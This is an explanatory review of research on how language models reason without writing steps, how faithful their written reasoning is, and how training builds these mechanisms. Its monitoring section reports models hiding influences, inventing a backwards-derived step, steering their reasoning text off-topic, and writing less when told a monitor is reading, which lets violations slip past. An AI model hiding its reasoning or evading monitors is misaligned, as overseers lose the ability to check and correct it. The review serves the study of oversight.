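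The model also attended to the filler dots. Without filler, the answer position at layer 40 directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, while a hundred dots received 18%. The dot positions themselves attended to the question, so they seem to relay information from it to the answer position.

To test whether the model uses the information in the dots, the researchers ran pairs of questions, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and Beethoven's age at death plus 93. They then replaced the values that attention heads read from the dots in the first run with those from the second. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

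A similar test on the equations changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% of the time to the answer that matched the transplanted value. Most of the changes were errors. The dots therefore contain information specific to the question that the model uses, but it doesn't rely on them alone and can still read the question directly.

Brauer and colleagues could often recover the hidden values without being told what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every dot and layer, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model, which identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. The intermediate results in these problems are single numbers or names, which makes them unusually easy to decode.

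### How many hops do models manage?

The theory gives an upper limit, but how many steps a model manages in practice has to be measured. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports scores for longer chains as well as for the two-hop questions on which Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. To answer one three-hop question, a model has to find Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska), and that state's flower (the goldenrod).

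Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, Gemini would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly. The sharper drop suggests that it reaches some limit after three hops, although the four-hop questions also use a different mix of facts.

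Filler greatly improved scores here. Without it, Gemini scored 18% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Repetition also lets the model use the whole question as it processes each word of the second copy.

A second comparison contrasts looking up facts in parallel with looking them up in series. One set of questions asks for the sum of two numbers, such as Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is that sum, which adds one lookup that depends on the earlier ones.

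| Question, answered immediately | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 86% | 89% |
| Element with that atomic number | 7% | 36% |

Both models can presumably name an element from its number easily when that is the whole question, but after the sum, this was the step where they usually failed. The second set left out facts about atomic numbers, so the two sets were not perfectly matched, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. The models also handled more facts in parallel better than more hops, though Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference.

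The number of layers can't fully explain these failures. In another test, Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match strings from one table to the next. With the question and tables repeated, it answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions more than 75% of the time. Its layers can therefore perform four simple lookups in series. Recalling a fact from the parameters probably takes more layers than finding it in a table, or gives a result in a form that the next lookup can't use. Balesni and colleagues suggest the second explanation for models that could not combine two invented facts.

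Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known. On the original set, Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Greenblatt had earlier found that Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 45% of a set of fairly easy competition math problems, or 51% with filler.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improved reasoning in the models the company released in November, so the best current systems may manage more steps without writing them down. This evidence is only indirect, because the improvement could come from the reasoning a model writes down.

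### Feeding vectors back

Developers can also remove the depth limit without any writing by changing how the network runs. Coconut, a method that Meta researchers introduced in 2024, reserves K positions after the question for vectors that need not correspond to any word. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, give the update rule as

zₖ = final-layer activation at the position before slot *k*
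input at slot *k* = zₖ

Coconut skips the usual conversion into a token. After K such steps, the model writes its answer normally. In the version Chang and colleagues describe, training rewards only the visible answer, so nothing directly requires the vectors to resemble written steps.

An activation at the top of the network is suited to predicting a word, while the bottom layer takes a word's embedding as input. Some models use the same matrix to embed words and to predict them, so a final activation that strongly predicts "21" also points roughly in the direction of the embedding for "21". Chang and colleagues found that latent reasoning worked much better in these models than in models with separate matrices.

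Looped models reuse layers instead of adding positions. The small network that succeeded on all four kinds of two-hop combination worked this way. In the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, the rule is

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where e is the processed input, R is a block of layers and sᵢ is the internal state after *i* rounds. The starting state s₀ is random, and a few final layers turn the last state into a prediction. The model can run more rounds on a harder problem without needing more parameters. Pan and colleagues cite a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a transformer can simulate a given number of written steps internally if it has enough layers, and looping is a cheap way to provide them.

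Both designs multiply opaque serial depth. A hundred Coconut steps in a model the size of GPT-3 would raise the depth from about 8,000 to about 800,000. Looping a 60-layer block twice only matches the depth of an ordinary 120-layer model, but a developer could loop it fifty times. Outsiders don't always know which designs companies use. Redwood Research notes that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and considers greater depth a possible cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

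### Do the vectors stand for steps?

Chang and colleagues tested whether the latent vectors of Coconut-style models with up to 8 billion parameters encode the steps a model would otherwise write. They ran an equivalent model that wrote out its reasoning, and recorded its activation at the end of each step. A linear map could predict these activations from the latent vectors at the corresponding stage. The map raised the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, by 0.61 over the unchanged latent vectors. When the researchers converted the latent vectors directly into words, the top word was right 38% of the time.

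They conclude that the vectors are compressed but faithful versions of written steps. Their own interventions give much weaker support for this.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Push an early vector towards the correct answer | 21.5–24.1% |
| Replace the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written steps with those from another problem | 95.0% |

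Removing the vectors left nearly nine in ten answers unchanged, though most should have changed if the vectors carried the reasoning. The third row shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but the researchers chose those edits to favour the correct answer, and such edits might work on many activations that play no special part in the reasoning.

In the most informative test, vectors transplanted from a different problem did less damage than no vectors at all, so part of the benefit may come from having something in those positions, whatever it contains. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30% for written steps. But we would expect about half to do so even if transplants had no consistent effect.

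These models use written steps and latent vectors differently, even though a linear map can relate one to the other. A model nearly always follows the steps it has written, but it mostly gets its answers without the latent vectors, perhaps through the same unwritten computation as an ordinary model. This result may not apply to looped models, whose answers have to pass through the repeated layers, though most of the computation could still happen in the first few rounds.

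## Is the written chain of thought the reasoning itself?

What a model writes before it answers can strongly affect the answer. When Chang and colleagues replaced a model's written steps with steps from another problem, 95% of its answers changed. But the claim that the chain of thought is the model's reasoning could mean three different things. Suppose a model answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49".

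| Claim | How it could be wrong here |
|---|---|
| The text causes the answer | The model had 49 before it began to write, and would have given it whatever the steps were |
| The text is complete | The user mentioned that a friend got 49, and this influenced the model |
| The text is true of the process | The model started from 49 and worked backwards to find steps that lead there |

A text can meet one of these conditions but not another. If a model invents a number and then calculates with it, the text causes the answer but misrepresents where the number came from. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, but they often test only one of the three conditions. Two studies that test different conditions can therefore reach different conclusions about whether models are faithful without contradicting each other.

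### How written steps produce an answer

In 2024 Cabannes and colleagues identified a type of attention head, which they called an iteration head, that uses the intermediate results a model has written. Pan and colleagues describe how the head attends to the model's earlier text and carries the latest result forward, for example by using "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

A simple case is working out whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The model can write a running answer after each bit:

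| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running answer | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd |

Each running answer depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the network can repeat the same short computation for each bit, using the text as its memory.

The mechanisms are less tidy in larger models. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied a Llama 2 model reasoning about invented categories and found several parallel pathways that produced the answer. Some used information from the written steps, while others took it directly from the question.

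Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, investigated when a model first has its answer. They gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", along with three worked examples. Following the format of the examples, the models repeated both equations, gave the value of B as 5, then returned to the equation for A, substituted 5 for B and got 6.

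The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe got B right about half the time and A only 18% of the time. While the model was writing, both figures rose to nearly 100%, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. When a problem included an equation that the model didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5, no probe got C right more than 44% of the time. The models apparently left most of the calculation until they had to write it down.

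Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching within the written steps often changed the final answer, but patching within the question rarely did. For example, they could change the 5 in "B = 5" by altering the activations at the "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just copied out, but altering them at the same equation in the question had almost no effect. So although the probes suggest that the model partly works out B as it reads the question, it doesn't seem to use that result later.

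The researchers conclude that the chain of thought is faithful, but this partly follows from the format of the worked examples. The model learns from them to copy out each equation before solving it, so it has little reason to look back at the original equation. The researchers also kept the written text fixed while they changed the activations, so their experiment tests whether the answer depends on the text. They explicitly set aside the question of what led the model to write that text.

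The result also may not apply to questions that need no working. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict a model's final answer before the model wrote anything. The probe worked on questions that the model could answer from general knowledge, such as some about sports, but not on a logic task that required several steps. Chains of thought also help less on questions that need no working. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which they greatly improved results mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and made little difference or did harm elsewhere.

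Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its written steps by damaging its silent reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did much worse on GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately, but its performance dropped substantially less when it could write out its steps. The researchers suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in those representations.

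This is probably right, but the design of the ablation may exaggerate the difference. The ablation excluded any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the model is about to write "21", "21" is among those tokens, so the ablation would not have removed it. When the model has to answer immediately, "21" is unlikely to be the next token, so the ablation can remove it.

### Which sentences matter

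Real chains of thought are much messier than Kudo and colleagues' equations. They contain plans, false starts and repetition, and a model may not need all of it. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured how much each sentence matters. They stopped a reasoning model just before a sentence and had it continue many times, so that it wrote something different in that place. They then compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. A sentence is important if

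answers when the sentence is kept ≠ answers when the model writes something else

and the size of the difference measures its importance.

One of their examples is the question of how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was likely to answer 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. The number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits. The sentence proposing the conversion contained no result, but it made the correct answer much more likely.

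Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than sentences that did a calculation. The calculations may still have been necessary, because if "6 × 16 = 96" is deleted and the plan still calls for that product, the model will usually write it again in other words.

A model's checks on its own reasoning also affect its answer. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* tests OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20b and 120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. Both solved it about 95% of the time when set to reason at length. They used six main patterns of reasoning, including systematic search and comparison with similar problems, and often checked their own moves. When the researchers corrected a mistaken check, the final solution became more accurate, and when they corrupted a correct one, it became less accurate.

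The study also traced this checking to particular parts of the network. Each layer of gpt-oss has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. A few experts strongly influenced whether the model checked its work, and the researchers could induce checking by adding those experts' combined output.

### What the text leaves out

Experiments that edit the chain of thought can show that it affects the model's answer, but they can't rule out other influences. To look for influences that the chain of thought omits, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the hint appears in the written reasoning.

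*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one version, the researchers reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). In another, the user suggested a particular answer. These changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer favored by the prompt. Only one mentioned the influence, and the others gave plausible-sounding reasons. These models are now very old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length.

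Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025, which Chen, Benton and colleagues describe in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and picked out the cases in which the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. The basic score is

faithfulness = switches where the chain of thought mentions using the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

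with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. The hints ranged from a user's opinion to an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The models were not leaving it out to save space, since the chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average.

It is less clear how much this matters for harder tasks. A model can pick the option a user recommends without writing any steps, so the hint can determine the answer within a forward pass. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR used hints complicated enough to require working out, and found that models nearly always worked them out in the text.

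Current models still leave some influences on their answers out of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which a second model, the monitor, judges whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. In a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of it. In the same set, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's answers sometimes stated what its chain of thought had left out, so the model wasn't consistently hiding the influence.

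A shift of this kind can also happen without any single chain of thought being wrong. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model recommends surgery in 40% of its answers to a question, and in 60% once the patient says they would prefer it. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the second case would have occurred anyway, so the reasons given for them may be accurate. Even a model that described its reasoning as well as it could might be unable to identify which of the recommendations were caused by the patient's preference.

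### Three calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare the written chain of thought with the computation inside the model, whereas hint tests compare it with other texts. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three similar problems that each end with multiplying a number by 5 and rounding down.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
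|---|---|---|
| 5 × √0.64 | The square root is 0.8, so the answer is 4 | Features for the square root of 64 led to 0.8 |
| 5 × cos(23423) | A value for the cosine, then an answer based on it | No sign that the model had calculated the cosine |
| 5 × cos(23423), where the user says they got 4 | The cosine is 0.8, so the answer is 4 | The 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 |

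In the last case the model worked backwards. It needed a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5, which is 0.8. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees, so neither unit gives 0.8.

The written solutions to the first and last problems are nearly identical, and both are internally consistent. A reader could detect the invented step only by checking the cosine, which would show that the number was wrong but not where it came from. The written 0.8 may well have caused the model to write 4 on the next line, so a test that edited the text would probably have found that the number affected the output.

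These are single examples from a model released in 2024, so they show that all three kinds of process occur but not how often. The finding that the model didn't calculate the cosine is weaker than the other two, because attribution graphs leave part of the computation unexplained.

### Can a model report what happens inside it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying, but when researchers asked for its method, it described carrying the one. The model may have learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, but none of the method that developed inside the network. The model may therefore have correctly described how people add without any access to how it added the numbers itself.

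In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test of whether a model's reports ever depend on its internal state. In the test, the researcher steers the model with the direction for a concept, such as "bread". Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the test to targeted neurosurgery.

The researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a thought, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about. Naming the concept correctly isn't enough, because adding "bread" to the activations makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever it is asked. The model also has to report that it has noticed something *before* it names the concept, when it can't yet have inferred the injection from its own text.

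*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models can sometimes do this, but that the ability is highly unreliable, with the best model succeeding about 20% of the time. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the model had never seen the task in training and had to notice the injection within a single forward pass. Anthropic's publicly available models almost never reported an injection when there was none, but some versions trained only to be helpful often did.

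Other researchers have repeated the test on other models, including in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). In the second paper, the researchers asked models that also process images to separate what they had seen from what they had "thought".

| Study | Success with an injected concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness* | About 20% noticed and named | Almost none in public models |
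| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 38.2% noticed, averaged over 500 concepts | None in the standard test |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | 31.3% named correctly | 3 in 972 trials |

The low rate of false alarms matters because a model that always reported an injection would also report every real one. *Did I See It or Think It?* also checked that the injection didn't simply make the model say yes. It asked the model 100 questions whose correct answer was no, and the model never answered yes.

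Detection rates varied widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected 55 of the 500 injected concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It did well with vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, but badly with irony and with ordinary objects such as pillows and mirrors. Even for the concepts it detected most often, it named the right one only about two-thirds of the time.

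Small changes to the prompt can also make these reports unreliable. The same study numbered its trials from 1 to 10, and found that some higher numbers, such as "Trial 30", led the model to report injections that had not occurred. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was right about injections 75.2% of the time under one prompt. Adding a document that encouraged introspection lowered its accuracy to 37.9%, mainly because its false alarm rate rose to 97%.

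The J-lens offers a partial explanation of where these reports come from. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments that injected J-lens directions while the model was reading the user's message. The model reported the injected concept in most trials, and after an injection of "lightning" it didn't mention lightning until it had to name the thought. The researchers also split ordinary concept directions into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. Injecting the first part produced almost as many reports as injecting pure J-lens directions, but injecting the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

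In the same study, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, although they had not injected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-lens while the model was processing the question. So the model's answer may have reflected something in its activations, even though the statement it was completing was false.

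Lindsey's original study also found that a model's judgement of its own output can depend on its earlier activations even when the reason it gives is false. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. If they had also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

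All these tests ask only whether a model can identify that a concept is present. To describe correctly how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report a procedure, including a last-digit path that runs in parallel with an estimate. Success at naming a concept such as garlic is little evidence that a model can report a procedure.

### Can people supervise a model by reading its reasoning?

Developers would like to use chains of thought to catch models that are about to do something harmful. A text can be useful for this even if it is incomplete and partly untrue, as long as it contains enough clues. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the opportunity is promising but fragile. The main reason for optimism goes roughly like this:

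1. A model can take only a limited number of dependent steps in one forward pass.
2. Some harmful plans need more steps than that.
3. So a model that carries out such a plan has to write some of its reasoning down, where a monitor can read it.

There is good evidence that the written chain of thought is the reasoning itself on hard problems. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem that it could solve only by writing at length. OpenAI reports that Astra often solved the problem, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol also could not solve the hidden problems without the monitor noticing. The researchers found no sign that Astra could disguise such reasoning as text about something else.

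The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that need little reasoning, and models can do a growing range of things without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, in a single forward pass, Astra can solve mathematics problems that correspond to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model also doesn't have to write down all the reasoning that it could.

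To measure how much a monitor can learn, OpenAI combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of violations and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. On this measure, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out information the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote more. It largely closed on several tests but remained on others, including the health questions with a patient's opinion.

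Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The table covers chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. The two earlier models reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI considered this kind of control unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring.

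Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, which is different from Astra hiding something on its own initiative. But in one test, just mentioning that a monitor was reading its reasoning led Astra to write less, and the monitor missed more violations. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all the violations. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, so a model whose reasoning is harder to read doesn't necessarily behave worse.

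OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it relies on two indirect measures, how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". In OpenAI's tests, monitors that can read the chain of thought still do substantially better than those that see only actions.

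Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For a question *x*, a chain of thought *z* and an output *y*, the information that the text provides is

log p(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log p(*y* | *x*)

If an output has a probability of 20% given the question alone and 80% given both the question and the chain of thought, the log of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. The method improved monitoring of all three models the researchers tried it on. Each model's reasoning had become less readable, in one case because training had rewarded the model for fooling a monitor.

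This reward is higher for text that predicts the output, whether or not the text accurately describes how the model produced that output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line "the cosine is 0.8" would score well, because it makes the answer 4 almost certain.

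## How does training produce these mechanisms?

A language model starts with random parameters. It can't add, plan a rhyme or recall how many legs a spider has, and the mechanisms for doing these things form during training. A large model's training text is too vast for anyone to know which facts appear together in it, so most studies of how reasoning forms use small networks trained from scratch on invented facts.

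### Memorising first, combining later

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. Each fact linked one entity to another, as "Barack's wife is Michelle" does. The training data also included two-hop questions with their answers, but these used only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5% (the unpractised facts) appeared only on their own.

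After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined facts it had practised. It had apparently memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same data, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Improvement that comes long after a network has memorised its training data is called grokking.

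With the logit lens, the bridge entity was readable at layer 5 even before grokking, but patching the activation there hardly affected the answer, so the network was probably linking whole questions directly to answers. During grokking, that activation came to affect the answer much more, as the upper layers learned to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues call the direct route the memorising circuit and the two-step route the generalising circuit.

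It is odd that training should replace a circuit that already answers every training question. The proposed explanation is that the generalising circuit has less to store. With F facts and φ two-hop training questions per fact, the number of items is roughly

memorising: F + φF
generalising: at most 2F

The generalising circuit needs second copies of facts in the upper layers, but it doesn't need stored answers to two-hop questions. In this experiment there were 7.2 training questions for each practised fact, so memorising meant storing about 314,000 items, while generalising meant storing at most 80,000. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours the circuit that stores fewer items.

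The explanation's predictions turned out to be correct. Grokking came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more questions per fact. At 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising the training questions. Adding more facts at the same ratio made no such difference.

The network never learned to combine unpractised facts, even after two million training steps, because its upper layers held no copies of them. The same kind of network succeeded with unpractised facts on a different task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. Neither age depends on the other, so the network can look up both in the same lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact.

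Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested mixed questions and found three stages. The network first memorises, then combines practised facts, and much later can also use an unpractised fact as the first hop, though the second hop must always be a practised fact. During the memorising stage, the logit lens already recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases, although the network couldn't yet use it. As the network improved, activations for the same bridge entity, reached through different questions, came to point in similar directions, so the upper layers could treat them alike.

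The long delay in grokking seems to come from a lack of practice. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that reuse their layers and added training questions that used each unpractised fact in both positions. With these questions, the networks formed the same circuit in about 300,000 training steps instead of a million. When the added questions covered only the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the networks didn't reach their answers through a correctly recovered bridge entity. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned to reason in steps.

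Looped networks can combine unpractised facts, but Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that this ability develops last, after the network has almost perfectly mastered new combinations of practised facts. Even in networks that reuse their layers, the circuit isn't fully general. When He and colleagues taught such networks 2,000 new facts, the networks could use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second.

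### The price of another hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a model needs to learn longer chains. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They then trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on all the facts plus a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table gives the smallest sample they tried that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

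| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed in training | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. Each extra hop therefore raised the number of questions required about tenfold, although three chain lengths are too few to establish an exact law. The network still generalised, since the share of questions it needed in training fell.

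The amount of training data needed depends mainly on the number of possible combinations, not the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

A curriculum also reduced the number of four-hop questions the network needed, from two million to 100,000. Training began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little, so the order mattered. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages build the first lookups in the shallow layers, and later stages add further lookups in the layers above.

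After training, the four-hop network worked through the chain layer by layer. Probes could read all the bridge entities at the last position before the answer. The researchers then patched in activations from questions that differed in only one entity of the chain. Changing the first entity had the most effect at layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect at higher layers.

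Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations and under an assumption about attention, the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for k hops, p bits of precision, d dimensions and H attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits, the denominator is over a million, so the theorem would allow a single layer to handle any chain in the experiment. The patching results are much better evidence that the network needs several layers.

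These are toy models, and tests on larger ones have been limited. GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters still needed a lot of data, as did GPT-2 models that had already been pretrained. Pan and colleagues describe a study of large-scale pretraining in which grokking happened at different times for different subjects and groups of data. If so, a large model would not learn to reason at any single moment. They also describe evidence that natural text contains too few combinations per fact to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic ones can help.

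A need for much more training data with each added hop would also explain why Gemini 3 Pro could answer a third of three-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, but hardly any four-hop ones. A shortage of layers would explain the same result, and that test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### New operations or better timing?

Researchers disagree about whether the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models teaches new operations or only when to use the ones a model already has. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the question unresolved. The case for timing goes roughly like this:

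1. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model itself produces.
2. If the model never produces a correct solution, it has no success to learn from.
3. So the solutions that training strengthens were already within the model's reach.

The weak point is the phrase "within reach". Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and the original model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the solution in 21% of attempts. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the ability to complete the whole solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training improves the skills a model already has until it can combine them.

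Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the timing view by building hybrids. A hybrid uses the base model, as it was before reasoning training, to write the text. The reasoning model reads along. Where the two would choose different next words, a small sparse autoencoder classifies what the reasoning model is doing, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers then steer the base model with a direction for that kind of step. The measure is

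share of gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table shows two pairs of 32-billion-parameter models. The first reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, and the second by distillation from DeepSeek's R1. MATH500 is a subset of the MATH problems.

| Training and test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
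| Reinforcement, MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation, GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation, MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three tests, hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the five whose training included imitation. For the first group, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. Steering in random directions of the same size made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%.

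This is good evidence that the base models could already carry out many of the steps, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning added only timing. The reasoning model follows the whole solution and determines when to intervene, and identifying when a result needs checking may be the hardest part of the problem. The larger models also recovered only about half of the gap on the harder tests. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for the distilled models could reflect a limit of their steering method rather than new mechanisms.

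A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's.

| Who chooses the tokens | Correct on an average attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
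| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, presumably because it led the model into a more careful style of solution. The later substitutions contributed more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce their effect. So the benefit depends on the trained model's decision at each of those points, and the experiment doesn't show how the model makes that decision.

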